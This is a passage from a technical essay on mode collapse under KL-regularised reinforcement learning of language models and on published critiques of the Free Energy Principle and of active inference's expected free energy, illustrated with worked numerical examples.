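*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces the lack of diversity to the objective itself. With a penalty weight of 0.001, which it describes as common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds favouring the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If two answers receive the same reward, the odds between them stay as they were under the reference model, whatever the weight, so a correct but unusual solution remains unusual compared with the standard one.

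This explains why training doesn't create diversity, but it can't explain why pass@k falls below its starting level. If the reference model solves a problem with probability A, the Gibbs distribution solves it with probability

A exp(β) / (A exp(β) + 1 − A)

which is always higher. At β = 5, for instance, a chance of 1 per cent becomes 60 per cent. A model that reached the optimum would do better at every number of tries on the problems it trained on, so the decline must come from training that misses the optimum or from effects on other problems.

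As the penalty weight shrinks, the Gibbs distribution approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains how training can miss this target. A real network usually can't represent it, so training ends at a different policy. In Dymetman's example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. One available policy keeps the proportions between the correct answers but is wrong 7 per cent of the time. Another is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but gives a single answer 88 per cent of the probability. The second policy diverges more from the reference model (1.22 nats against 0.44), but once the penalty weight falls below about 0.064, its higher accuracy gives it the better score despite the loss of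 nearly all the variety.

Some remedies change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to good answers that the reference model considers unlikely, just large enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. If the reference model makes one correct answer nine times as likely as another and w = 0.001, the less likely answer needs a bonus of about 0.002. They report more diversity without a loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. The exact optimum would be less attractive for long texts, because every correct response would be equally likely and far more of them are rambling than concise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the reward of each outcome by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. The KL penalty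 is then needed only to keep the model near the reference.

### The direction of the divergence

Others change the penalty. Machine-learning researchers call KL(p ‖ p₀), the divergence in the free-energy objective, the reverse KL, and KL(p₀ ‖ p) the forward KL. The forward version penalises a model heavily for giving up responses that the reference model often produces. As GX-Chen and colleagues show, its optimum has a different form:

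p(a) = w p₀(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For three responses with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a uniform reference, the two penalties give these probabilities.

| Penalty | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 |
| Forward KL | 0.647, 0.220, 0.133 | 0.906, 0.062, 0.032 |

With a weak penalty, the forward KL keeps much more of the reference model's variety, including the bad responses, than the reverse KL does. Both preserve the reference model's odds between equally good responses.

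Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics and database queries, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty still solved only about 85 per cent of the problems they could solve before training. Forward KL and a symmetric alternative improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO. Both were used in a method that applies the penalty only to problems the original model already solved reliably, which may account for some of the improvement.

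*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), by contrast, found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random. *SAGE* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to weaken or replace the usual penalty can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, with lower pass@1 or exploitation of the reward. The best direction of KL seems to depend on whether the developer wants one good answer or a range of them.

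These comparisons are also less reliable than they look, because the software may not apply the penalty the developers intended. For a response drawn from p, log(p/p₀) is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. But if the software differentiates this estimate while treating the response as fixed, the average gradient is zero, so there is no penalty. Another popular estimate, p₀/p − 1 − log(p₀/p), is also unbiased, but differentiating it in the same way gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, identified errors of this kind in several implementations. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that biased gradients can destabilise training or cause it to collapse, and that unbiased ones produced better models on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

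### What the training objective says about the model

A developer can use the equivalence with the free-energy objective to identify the optimal distribution for a given reward, reference model and β. This distribution predicts a trained model's responses only to the extent that training gets close to it. Early stopping, limited network capacity or an incorrect gradient can each keep the model from reaching it.

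Even a model that reached the optimum exactly would not have to compute the trade-off between reward and divergence when it answers a prompt. The training software computes the KL penalty, and the developers can delete the reference model once training ends. The finished network does essentially the same arithmetic for each token whether its probabilities match the reference model's or differ greatly. The developers choose β, and it doesn't measure how much time, memory or computing power the model has.

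A language model could still be boundedly rational in the way a hurried chess player is, but showing this would take separate evidence. An experimenter could give one trained model different limits on the length of its reasoning and check whether a single default, fixed utilities and one β per limit predict its answers, as Ortega and Stocker did with people. The model could pass or fail the test whether or not its developers had used a KL penalty.

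## The argument for the Free Energy Principle and the objections to its mathematics

A person or a language model might not choose as the free-energy objective predicts. According to the Free Energy Principle, by contrast, anything that persists will look as if it were minimising variational free energy. Friston and his co-workers derive this mathematically in five steps.

1. A thing and its surroundings together form one system. Its state x changes through a regular drift f(x) plus random noise. In time the system reaches a steady state, in which it keeps moving but each configuration has a fixed probability p(x).
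2. The variables fall into four groups. Internal states (μ) and external states (η) influence each other only through sensory states (s) and active states (a). Internal states don't influence sensory ones, and external states don't influence active ones. Together s and a form a Markov blanket, so μ and η are independent given s and a.
3. The surprisal of a state is S(x) = −log p(x), which is high for improbable states. In a steady state, one can write the drift as f = −Γ∇S + Q∇S, where ∇S is the slope of the surprisal. The first term, scaled by the noise strength Γ, runs downhill towards more probable states. The second, called solenoidal flow, circles around at constant probability. If Q does not couple the wrong groups, internal and active states descend the surprisal of the thing's own states, apart from some circling.
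4. Each blanket state has an expected internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If the expected internal state determines that distribution, an observer can treat it as encoding a belief about what lies outside.
5. Variational free energy is the surprisal plus the KL divergence of this belief from the true distribution of external states. If the belief is accurate, the divergence is zero and descending the surprisal also descends the free energy. The thing therefore looks as if it were doing Bayesian inference.

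Step 3 requires so little that it applies even to a river whose level tends to return to its average. If s is the deviation from the average, its drift is −s and the noise gives it a variance of 1, then the surprisal is s²/2 plus a constant. The slope of the surprisal is s, so descending it at Γ = 1 gives the same drift of −s. The river "minimises surprisal" only in the sense that it spends most of its time near its usual level.

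The derivation has changed considerably. In papers from 2005 to about 2010, Friston argued informally that an organism has to stay within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid surprising ones. He added the blanket and the steady state in *Life as we know it* (2013). *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) ruled out solenoidal coupling between internal and external states, and a version from about 2022 uses the probabilities of whole paths through time instead of single states. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still starts from a steady state and a blanket, but describes inference as an additional interpretation of the dynamics.

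### Two ponds and a missing blanket

Step 2 combines two conditions. The inside and the outside do not influence each other directly, and they are statistically independent given the present state of the blanket. Friston's 2013 paper defined the blanket by the first condition, and later papers defined it by the second. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither condition implies the other.

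To see why, suppose the river feeds two ponds, which affect neither the river nor each other. Each pond drifts towards the river's level, and all three levels receive independent noise of equal strength:

ds/dt = −s + noise

dη/dt = s − η + noise

dμ/dt = s − μ + noise

We can call one pond the inside, the other the outside, and the river the blanket, with no active states. The ponds' levels have a correlation of 0.33. If we look only at moments when the river is at one particular level, the correlation falls only to 0.20, because both ponds still hold water from earlier floods. The river's present level doesn't record those floods, so it can't fully separate the ponds.

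Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied how often this happens in weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest kind that can stay out of equilibrium. If we ignore products of coupling strengths, every system with the required pattern of influence has a blanket. If we include them, most systems lose it, except where the terms cancel or the coupling has a special pattern. For instance, if the ponds responded to the river a tenth as strongly, fixing the river's level would leave a correlation of only 0.0025, but the correlation would have been only 0.005 beforehand, so the blanket would remove just half of a very weak dependence.

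Nonlinear systems have the same problem. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, simulated two coupled Lorenz systems, which are standard models of chaos with three variables each. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket there after approximating the steady state by a Gaussian distribution. Using ten million simulated trajectories and no such approximation, they found that the inside and outside remained dependent given the blanket. (They note that the earlier paper claimed a blanket only for the approximation.)

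They also calculated the exact steady states of networks of six randomly coupled on-off units. When the couplings were symmetric, the network settled into thermodynamic equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. With asymmetric couplings it stayed out of equilibrium, and the further it was from equilibrium, the more the inside and outside tended to depend on each other. This is a difficulty for a theory of life, because organisms must stay out of equilibrium to survive. However, the calculations don't show what happens in large networks.

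Vicente Raja and colleagues drew a more general conclusion in *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021). According to Ramstead's summary in *One person's modus ponens* (2022), they argue that the principle can describe only systems that have a Markov blanket, and that some interesting systems have none, so the principle cannot describe them. A candle flame, for example, has a boundary that is always changing and matter that is always being replaced, so no fixed set of molecules can serve as its blanket.

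### Restricting the principle, or enlarging the system

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to an early version of the critique by Biehl and colleagues. They accept that the two blanket conditions are independent, but say that the principle applies only where both hold. They admit that early formulations did not make this explicit, and call much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission".

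This reply answers the logical objection, but anyone applying the principle to a cell must now first show that the cell has a blanket, and having a membrane is not enough to show that. The ponds satisfy the condition on influence and have a steady state, yet the restricted principle doesn't cover them.

Another reply is that real systems have far more than six variables. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) works out when a system with a Gaussian steady state and the required pattern of influence has a blanket. Under the paper's standard form of the flow, the condition applies to each pair of one external state and one internal state. For each sensory state, we multiply its solenoidal coupling with the external state by its statistical dependence on the internal state, and these products must add up to zero.

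Heins and Da Costa argue that this becomes likely in large systems with few connections. Suppose that only three couplings and three dependences are nonzero, at random places in a list of n sensory states. The sum is zero if their places don't overlap, and the chance of that is 29 per cent for n = 10, 91 per cent for n = 100 and 99 per cent for n = 1,000.

However, a blanket has to separate every internal state from every external state. With a thousand of each, about 9,000 of the million pairs would still be dependent at that rate. Physical connections are also not random. States on either side of a boundary tend to share neighbours, so overlaps are most likely there. Adding a million ponds on other rivers would make the average pair nearly independent, but the two original ponds would be as dependent as before.

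Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket in general, and say that whether real systems are sparse in the required way still has to be checked. For nonlinear systems, they add the condition that the solenoidal coupling between two states must not depend on any third state.

Ramstead is more confident, citing a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that nearly all systems have blankets as their size grows without limit. He uses it to reject the premise that some interesting systems have none. The blankets in the proof are "soft", meaning they allow some dependence between the states they separate. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it tends to zero as the system grows. This is a reasonable argument for approximate blankets in very large systems, but it does not establish the exact independence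 in step 2. The later steps would therefore need estimates of how much error the remaining dependence causes in a system of a given size.

### Blankets made of histories

The path-based version avoids the problem with the ponds. If we know the river's whole history, and not just its present level, we know every flood that reached both ponds. The remaining uncertainty about each pond comes from its own noise and starting level, so the ponds are independent if one pond's noise and starting level are independent of the other's.

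Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore treat the boundary's path over time as the blanket. Given that path, the inside and outside are independent because neither directly influences the other and their noise is independent. They say explicitly that systems with this structure do not generally have blankets in their steady states, which is what Biehl and Aguilera and their colleagues had argued.

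They also let the boundary move. Their algorithm uses observations of a system's small parts to label each one as internal, boundary or environment, choosing labels that give a simple account of how the parts affect one another. A part's label can change over time. In simulations, the algorithm correctly labelled the parts of several systems, including a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle and a cell. It treats the burning region of the fuse as the same object even as that region moves through new material, so a flame's turnover of matter is no longer a reason to deny that it has a blanket.

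This is the best reply to Raja and colleagues' examples, but it means that a blanket shows less. In a system with only local influences and independent noise, the history of almost any closed band will separate the two sides. Beck and Ramstead accept that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system in two. Whether any of these divisions is a real boundary is a separate, philosophical dispute. Step 3 also needs a new derivation, because its surprisal comes from a steady state over single moments.

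### A chemical test from 2026

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tested the steady-state condition on the Gray–Scott model, in which one chemical feeds a second that speeds up its own production. At suitable settings, the second chemical gathers into spots that grow, divide, compete for the first chemical and die, a little like a population of cells.

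Pearson measured the average concentration of the second chemical inside each spot and in a ring just outside it. He used the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. A single long run gave about 96,000 observations of spots. In a linear test, controlling for the flow removed only 38 per cent of the variance that the inside and outside shared. He also estimated the mutual information between inside and outside, which also captures nonlinear dependence and is zero if they are independent.

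| What Pearson held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Holding the flow fixed made the dependence stronger. According to Pearson, this is because the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. If we know that difference, learning the concentration on one side tells us something about the other. Similarly, if we know that two people's ages differ by five years, learning one person's age tells us something about the other's.

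An advocate of the principle could object that a flow is the wrong kind of blanket, since the theory requires states of the boundary. The concentrations at the edge are a better candidate, but they removed only about a fifth of the dependence. They are just two averages for each spot, so a more detailed description of the edge might remove more. Pearson found that a band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius does separate the inside from what lies beyond the band. But he points out that the same would be true in any field with short-range interactions, so this separation is not evidence that spots infer anything.

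### Motion that is not descent

Step 3 can fail even with a blanket. Biehl and colleagues found that the 2013 paper had dropped some solenoidal terms from the equations of motion without saying so. In general, these terms make an internal state's drift depend on how the surprisal changes in other directions, for instance along the sensory states. The 2019 version kept the terms linking internal and active states, but Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that satisfies both blanket conditions and still violates the 2019 equations.

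Descending the surprisal does not fully account for the inner pond's drift, which is s − μ, where s and μ are the levels of the river and the pond relative to their averages. Descending the joint surprisal of the river and pond in the pond's direction would give a drift of 0.4s − 0.8μ. If the river is 2 above its average and the pond is at its average, the pond rises at a rate of 2, but descent accounts for only 0.8 of that. The other 1.2 is solenoidal flow, which depends on the slope of the surprisal in the river's direction.

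Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply by stating the missing assumption, which limits the principle to systems in which solenoidal flow does not link internal or active states with sensory or external ones. In these systems, the terms that Biehl and colleagues identified are zero. Solenoidal flow can still link external with sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air, or active with internal states, as in the rhythms of breathing.

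Aguilera and colleagues find that, in weakly coupled linear systems, assuming no solenoidal coupling between the four groups forces every influence between groups to be symmetric, so each group must affect another exactly as strongly as the other affects it. Living things generally do not interact with their surroundings in this way. A cell, for example, takes in some substances and expels others. Friston and his co-authors use a less strict assumption, but Aguilera and colleagues say it raises similar problems and that its connection with free energy is unclear.

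Biehl and colleagues add that a strict version of the assumption turns the four groups into a chain. External states interact with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal, so sensory states can't affect internal states directly. Friston and colleagues accept this chain as a special case and compare it to a bacterium whose surface senses the surroundings while filaments beneath it act as the active states. The chain is a reasonable model of a simple cell, but it would be a strange model of an animal, because it would mean that the eyes could affect the brain only through the muscles.

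*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that a lack of solenoidal coupling was never meant as a strict test of whether something is a system. If so, the rarity of systems without this coupling doesn't show that few things exist in the principle's sense. But the reply doesn't restore the derivation for systems with the coupling, because step 3 relied on its absence to get from the drift to descent on surprisal.

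### A counterexample to the free energy lemma

Steps 4 and 5 originally rested on what Friston called the free energy lemma. According to the lemma, there is always a belief q(η | μ), a distribution over external states that depends only on the internal state, such that internal and active states descend the resulting free energy. Biehl and colleagues disproved this with a very simple system. Its active state wanders around zero and pushes on the external state:

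da/dt = −a + noise

dη/dt = a/2 − η + noise

The sensory and internal states fluctuate on their own, with no effect on anything else. The system has a steady state and satisfies both blanket conditions.

In the steady state, a has a variance of 1, so its surprisal is a²/2 plus a constant. Gradient descent on this surprisal gives the correct drift, −a. Given a, the external state has a mean of a/4 and a variance of 17/16. The mean is only a/4 because the external state follows the active state at half strength and with a delay.

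The lemma requires the same drift to come from descending the free energy, which adds KL(q ‖ p(η | a)) to the surprisal. If the belief q has mean m, the part of this divergence that varies with a is

(8/17) (m − a/4)²

Suppose m = 0. The extra term is then a²/34, which adds a/17 to the slope. Descending the free energy gives a drift of −18a/17, which is too fast. To get the correct drift, the belief's mean would have to equal a/4 for every a. But the belief depends only on the internal state, which has no connection with a. No such belief exists, so the lemma is false.

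The lemma was supposed to hold for every system that met its conditions, so an example with an isolated internal state counts against it, even if nobody would expect such a state to have beliefs about anything. Biehl and colleagues also give an example in which all four variables interact. In that example, the active state's motion requires the belief's mean to fall as the internal state rises, while the internal state's motion requires the mean to rise.

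They then show that the lemma would not be enough even where it holds. If the four variables form a chain, each coupled only to its neighbours, the external state has mean s/2 and variance 1 given the sensory state s. A belief with a fixed mean m and the same variance satisfies the lemma, because its divergence from the true conditional distribution, ½(m − s/2)², does not change with the active or internal state. With m = 10 and s = 0, the divergence is 50 nats. An agent with this belief would be badly wrong about the world, yet its internal states would still count as descending free energy.

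Friston and colleagues reply that the belief should depend on the expected internal state given the blanket, rather than on the internal state at each moment. As Biehl and colleagues note, this is a different theory from the one in the 2013 paper, and their counterexamples to the lemma did not address it. The newer theory excludes the simple counterexample by assumption. In that counterexample, the expected internal state is zero for every value of the active state a, while the expected external state varies with a, so the expected internal state can't encode it.

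The change makes it harder to say whose beliefs these are. The expected internal state given the blanket depends only on the blanket. In the original pond example, the inner and outer ponds both have an expected level of s/2. We can therefore say that the inner pond's expected level encodes a belief about the outer pond, but we can calculate both expected levels from the river's level alone. If there is a true Markov blanket, the actual internal state adds nothing to what the blanket reveals about the present external state.

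Friston and colleagues also distinguish two ways to handle inaccurate beliefs. We can define the belief as the true distribution of external states given the blanket. The divergence is then always zero and the inference is exact, but free energy equals surprisal, so step 5 redescribes step 3 without adding a prediction. Or we can give the belief a convenient form, such as a Gaussian, and accept some error. An error that is the same everywhere doesn't affect the motion, because the motion depends only on slopes, but they concede that nothing guarantees the error will be the same everywhere. They conclude that the principle does not imply that systems minimise variational free energy, only that one can read them as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

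### Average motion and the motion of an average

Aguilera and colleagues argue that even if all these assumptions hold, we can infer little from the result about what a particular system will do, because the derivation conflates two quantities. One is the average drift of the external state over all the occasions when the blanket has a certain value. The other is how the best guess about the external state changes as the blanket changes.

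In the original pond example, the outer pond's average rate of change and the rate of change of the best guess about it can have opposite signs. If the river is 2 above its average, the best guess is that the outer pond is 1 above its own. The pond is then rising at an average rate of 2 − 1 = 1, because it is still catching up with the river. But the river is falling back at a rate of 2, so the best guess about the pond is falling at a rate of 1.

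The ponds break the principle's assumptions, but a modified version meets them. In this version, each pond and the river influence each other equally, at half the original strength. The river is now an exact blanket and there is no solenoidal flow. With the river at 2, the best guess for the outer pond is still 1, and the pond's average drift is 1 − 1 = 0. The best guess already has the lowest surprisal for that river level, so descent on surprisal would not move it. Yet the best guess falls at an expected rate of 0.5, because the river's level is falling at a rate of 1.

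In simulations of systems with random couplings, Aguilera and colleagues found that a variable driven by the average drift soon diverged from the real best guess, even when the noise was very weak. But they also found that linear systems often satisfy another of the principle's assumptions, that a map exists from the expected internal state to the expected external state. This map doesn't depend on having a blanket, and the original ponds have such a map without a blanket.

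Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledge that earlier papers were ambiguous about the motion of the most likely state. But they argue that Aguilera and colleagues misread how surprisal and variational free energy are related, especially in their slopes and minima. Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, and compared this to averaging a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus.

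That retreat avoids a false claim about individual trajectories, but gives up much of what made the principle interesting to biologists. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which can't be used to predict what one animal will do next. Organisms also learn, so two animals with the same sensory input may act differently because of their different histories. Averaging over all the histories that could have led to the present input removes those differences.

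### Whether the objections reach the free-energy objective

None of these objections affects the free-energy objective itself. The Gibbs distribution follows from only the actions, their utilities, the default policy and β. The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella makes one choice, so there is no steady state and nothing for a Markov blanket to separate. Sequential decisions require a world model but not a steady state, since a game of chess can end without reaching one.

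The nearest thing to a blanket is the history of observations and actions on which the doctor bases her choices. Given that whole history, her next action is independent of the patient's disease. This resembles the path-based blanket of Beck and Ramstead. But the modeller assumes this blanket as a description of what the doctor can see, rather than deriving it from the fact that she persists. If the doctor also notices something the model leaves out, the modeller can add it to the observations.

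Biehl and colleagues make a similar distinction within Friston's own work. Their critique concerns only the attempt to show that agents that minimise free energy must arise, so it does not apply to models that simply assume such an agent. The objections do, however, undermine an argument from the principle to the objective. Somebody who says that people trade utility against a KL penalty because everything that persists minimises free energy would need all five steps, and would still have to explain where the utilities, the default and β come from.

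## Active inference: preferences as beliefs and the expected free energy

Active inference accounts for utilities by treating what an agent wants as a kind of expectation. In an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, a thirsty person predicts that he is drinking a glass of water. The prediction is false, and he removes the error by fetching one. On this account, explaining his behaviour requires no desire beyond a general tendency to reduce prediction errors.

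The agent's preference model C is a probability distribution over observations or states. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) makes C proportional to exp(βR), where R is reward, much as the Path Divergence Objective does. At β = 1, if one observation is nine times as probable as another under C, its reward is higher by log 9 ≈ 2.2.

### Expected free energy in two forms

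Active inference ranks plans by their expected free energy G, and the plan with the lowest G is best. One form is

G = KL(predicted observations ‖ C) + average of H(observations given the state)

The KL term is the risk, or how far the agent's predicted observations are from its preferred ones. The other term is the ambiguity, or how unpredictable the observations would still be if the agent knew the hidden state. The other usual form is

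G = −(average of log C) − information gain

Information gain is the average KL divergence of the agent's posterior beliefs about the hidden state, given an observation, from its prior beliefs. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so the two forms are equal.

Suppose someone in a windowless room can turn on one of three screens. The first is a live view of the weather outside, which is equally likely to be sunny or rainy. The second shows sun or rain at random, and the third always shows a recording of a sunny day. Her preference distribution, C, gives probability 0.9 to seeing sun and 0.1 to seeing rain.

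| Screen | Risk | Ambiguity | −(average of log C) | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.511 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Random | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Recording | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

She turns on the recording. If her preference were weaker, 0.7 against 0.3, G would be 0.087 for the live screen and 0.357 for the recording, and she would choose the live screen instead. An agent that maximised the average of log C would choose the recording in both cases, because none of her decisions depends on the weather. Minimising expected free energy gives an agent a reason to seek information even when it has no use for it.

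### Why not sit in a dark room?

One objection is that organisms that act to minimise surprise should look for a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) restates the reply by saying that an organism minimises the entropy of its states given the model it has inherited and learned, rather than their entropy as such. If darkness has a probability of 1 per cent under a person's model, every moment in the dark has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, however monotonous the room is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect to be in a dark room.

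This gives the person a reason to leave if her model doesn't adapt to the room. Colin Klein (2018) doubted that prediction can motivate at all. Somebody lying in the dark can accurately forecast growing hunger, but "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, generalized the difficulty. An agent that predicts it will drink, but isn't drinking, can remove the mismatch by finding water or by dropping the prediction, and dropping the prediction is often easier.

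One way out is to make some predictions immune to evidence, but people stop predicting that they will drink when thirsty if they are on a religious fast or a hunger strike, or if they learn that the water is unsafe. Adding an exception for each case turns the prediction into a description of what people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had replied that such a claim is either false or flexible enough to fit any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone make the same objection to "we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will".

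*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) responds that predictions differ in precision, the weight the brain gives them. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. The order of priority isn't fixed, so a hunger striker's commitment can outrank the prediction of a full stomach. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops a similar idea and calls the prioritised predictions "first priors".

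The question then becomes why these predictions have priority. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, argue that the answer reintroduces desire. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation and an optimistic host predicts a feast, and each prediction is optimistic because it matches what that person wants. Bodily needs can't explain their priority either, because few people would stay in a dark room even if a thermostat and a drip met all those needs.

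They also point out that people often predict things they hope to prevent. A man who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash and ask his friends to watch him. If predictions motivated people to fulfil them, his prediction should make him drink more, and his friends' predictions should make them encourage him.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give a different explanation of why an agent would leave the dark room. Exploring increases prediction error now but reduces it in the long run. This explanation works well for a young animal in an unfamiliar place, but less well for Sun and Firestone's example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, or for somebody rereading a poem she knows by heart. Sun and Firestone also object that nobody has said how long the long run is.

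Much of this dispute depends on whether the agent has one probability distribution or two. Older papers often used the same symbol for what the agent prefers and what its model predicts. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) separates the two into a forecast and a target, and *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) likewise specifies an agent by a prediction model and a preference model. With two distributions, the worried drinker can give a drunken evening a probability of 0.7 in his forecast and 0.05 in his target, and he acts to bring the forecast closer to the target.

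This solves the problem of pessimistic predictions. It also amounts to accepting Sun and Firestone's main point, since a target that is separate from the forecast and guides action functions as a desire. Writing desires as probabilities is legitimate, but it doesn't explain them.

### Free energy carried into the future

Advocates of expected free energy often derive it from the Free Energy Principle. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to choose plans that keep free energy low, since otherwise it wouldn't be that kind of agent. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this argument doesn't establish which future quantity the agent should minimise.

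Variational free energy compares the agent's beliefs after an observation with its model. The obvious extension keeps this formula and averages it over the observations that the agent predicts. Millidge and colleagues call the result the free energy of the future. Expected free energy instead uses the agent's beliefs before the observation, and the two differ by exactly the information gain:

G = free energy of the future − information gain

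The natural extension of variational free energy to future observations discourages exploration. Variational free energy includes a penalty for moving beliefs away from the prior, which protects against reading too much into the data. When the agent is choosing a plan, the same penalty counts against plans it would learn from. If C replaces the model's probabilities for observations given the state, the free energy of the future is 1.204 + 0.693 = 1.897 for the live screen and 1.204 for the random one, so the woman would choose the random screen over the live weather.

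The size of the penalty depends on how one writes the preferences into the model. If the model combines C with the agent's correct beliefs about the state after each observation, the penalty cancels and both screens score 1.204. In this version she is indifferent to information, so neither version gives her the curiosity that active inference is supposed to produce.

Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on the average surprisal under C, just as variational free energy is for the surprisal of data. Expected free energy is generally below that average (0.511 against 1.204 for the live screen). An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by learning more, without getting more of what it prefers. They conclude that the information term is there by construction, though this doesn't make expected free energy a bad objective.

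Their own proposal is the free energy of the expected future, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. It equals G minus the ambiguity. They say agents using it will explore in the same way as agents using G, because it contains the same information-gain term. The screens are a counterexample, since the live and random screens both score 0.511. With exact Bayesian updating, the free energy of the expected future reduces to the risk, which depends on how often each picture appears and not on what the picture reveals. Subtracting the ambiguity rewards unpredictable observations, and this reward exactly offsets the random screen's lack of information.

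Bert de Vries and colleagues (2025) show in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that minimising a variational free energy does yield planning by expected free energy if one first adds preferences and "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. Existing inference algorithms can then do the planning. But the epistemic priors favour informative plans, so the derivation assumes curiosity from the start, and Millidge and colleagues' objection stands.

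The formulas for G do not all agree either. Champion and colleagues examine whether four of them follow from one definition. They can recover all four from risk over observations plus ambiguity, provided that the target links observations to states exactly as the agent's world model does, but they know of no rigorous justification for starting there. Starting from risk over states plus ambiguity can be justified, but only two of the four formulas then follow.

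The condition on the target also limits which preferences an agent can have. Suppose the live screen showed the wrong weather one time in five. Even an agent that wanted only sunny weather could then give seeing sun a target probability of at most 0.8, so the woman's 0.9 would not be allowed.

The formulas can differ even when they share a definition. For an agent that has only the random screen and whose target gives sunny weather a probability of 0.9, the risk over states is 0.511. The risk over observations is 0, because the screen shows sun half the time under both the forecast and the target.

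### When active inference maximises reward

With C proportional to exp(βR), a large β makes reward outweigh everything else in G. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks one that keeps its future states varied and its observations informative.

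An agent that fixes its sequence of actions in advance can miss out on reward. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two rooms. Turning left in one room, or right in the other, earns a reward of 1, and a wrong turn earns nothing. The agent can also skip the corridor and take a sure 0.7. If it can see which room it is in before it turns, it should enter, because it will always get 1. But "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each earn only 0.5 on average, so an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the 0.7. This is why Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues find that standard active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans a single step ahead. A recursive version, sophisticated inference, works out what the agent would do in each later situation, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps if its inferences are exact.

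Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses the same limitation to explain why the information term is useful. Information already has value under reward maximisation because it improves later decisions. Suppose the woman can go for a walk, worth 1 in the sun and −1 in the rain, or stay in for 0, and that sun and rain are equally likely. Her expected reward is 0 without information and 0.5 if she watches the live screen first. An agent that plans as if it will never update its beliefs misses this benefit, and a bonus for information gain partly makes up for it.

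The replacement is rough. If the walk were worth 10 or −10, watching the live screen would be worth 5, but the information gain would still be 0.693 nats. Wei proves that the bonus lowers an upper bound on the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy, which is weaker than proving that it lowers the shortfall itself. The proof assumes that every observation carries at least 2 nats, almost three times as much as any yes-or-no answer can, and that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent from pursuing information at the expense of reward.

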